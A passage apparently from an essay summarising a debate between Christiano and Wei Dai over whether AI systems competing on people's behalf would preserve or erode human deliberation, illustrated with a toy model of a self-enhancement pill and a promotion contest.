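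Christiano admits that the separation would be imperfect. Talking to other people is an essential part of deliberation, but it also gives people a chance to manipulate one another. The separation would also make bargaining harder. Before anyone knows who will win, Bea and Carl might both promise to treat the loser well. If their AI systems settle who wins while Bea and Carl are still talking, the winner has less reason to promise anything.

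Wei Dai objects, partly on historical grounds, that competition may be what has kept deliberation sane. In this account, the European Enlightenment's habits of argument spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' standard of living. Without competition, habits of thought might drift as clothing fashions do, because people hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence. New technology can also disrupt these habits unintentionally, as Wei Dai thinks cable news and social media have done. And if people reason partly to win status and allies, it is unclear why they would keep reasoning well once AI systems won these for them.

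Christiano agreed that losing this check is frightening, but saw little evidence for widespread and permanent backsliding. Many stories of societies that get stuck seem to depend on violence or insecure property, which the proposal is meant to remove. Half of the 20% loss that Christiano guessed at would come from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Competition might prevent half of that avoidable loss and little of the rest, so keeping it would save only about 5% of the future's potential value. Christiano thought much of the danger came from people using AI to commit themselves permanently to a bad idea, which restrictions on such commitments would address more directly than competition. Wei Dai replied that severe backsliding was already visible in politics, and asked why Christiano expected people to recover from it.

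Neither side has much data. Wei Dai's examples show that people's reasoning can get worse within a few years, but not that it would stay worse for centuries, and all the examples come from societies that were still competing. Limited competition might keep some of the benefits of full competition. Christiano mentions states that try to attract residents by being good places to live, which seems less likely to reward a work pill than competition over output would be.

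The proposal would reduce the pressure to enhance only to the extent that it lowered the stakes of the contests people compete in. In the promotion game, enhancing is worthwhile when *V*/2 is greater than 20, which means the prize *V* must be worth more than 40. If an AI system already earned Bea a good living, a promotion might be worth only 30 to her, and she could ignore Carl's pill. To receive that income, she would need to own such a system or have a claim on the income from someone else's. People without either would still have to compete for whatever paid work was left.

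Some prizes would keep their value, because AI systems can't make everybody the most admired singer in the choir. People might still enhance themselves to win that kind of standing, or to help them deliberate. If Carl thinks twice as fast as Bea, he will come to every negotiation better prepared, and she may feel she has to keep up. Christiano's advice to go slowly helps her only if others follow it or agree not to exploit her delay, so the proposal would still need some agreement about enhancement.

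The proposal would also take effect late for many people. Ana and Bea already face pressure from rivals who use AI, whereas the proposal needs systems that people can trust to compete without supervision. Anyone whose values had changed by then would bring their new values into the period of deliberation. Bea's new values make the enhancer worth 10 to her even without a promotion to win, so she would have no reason to stop taking it when the competition ended.
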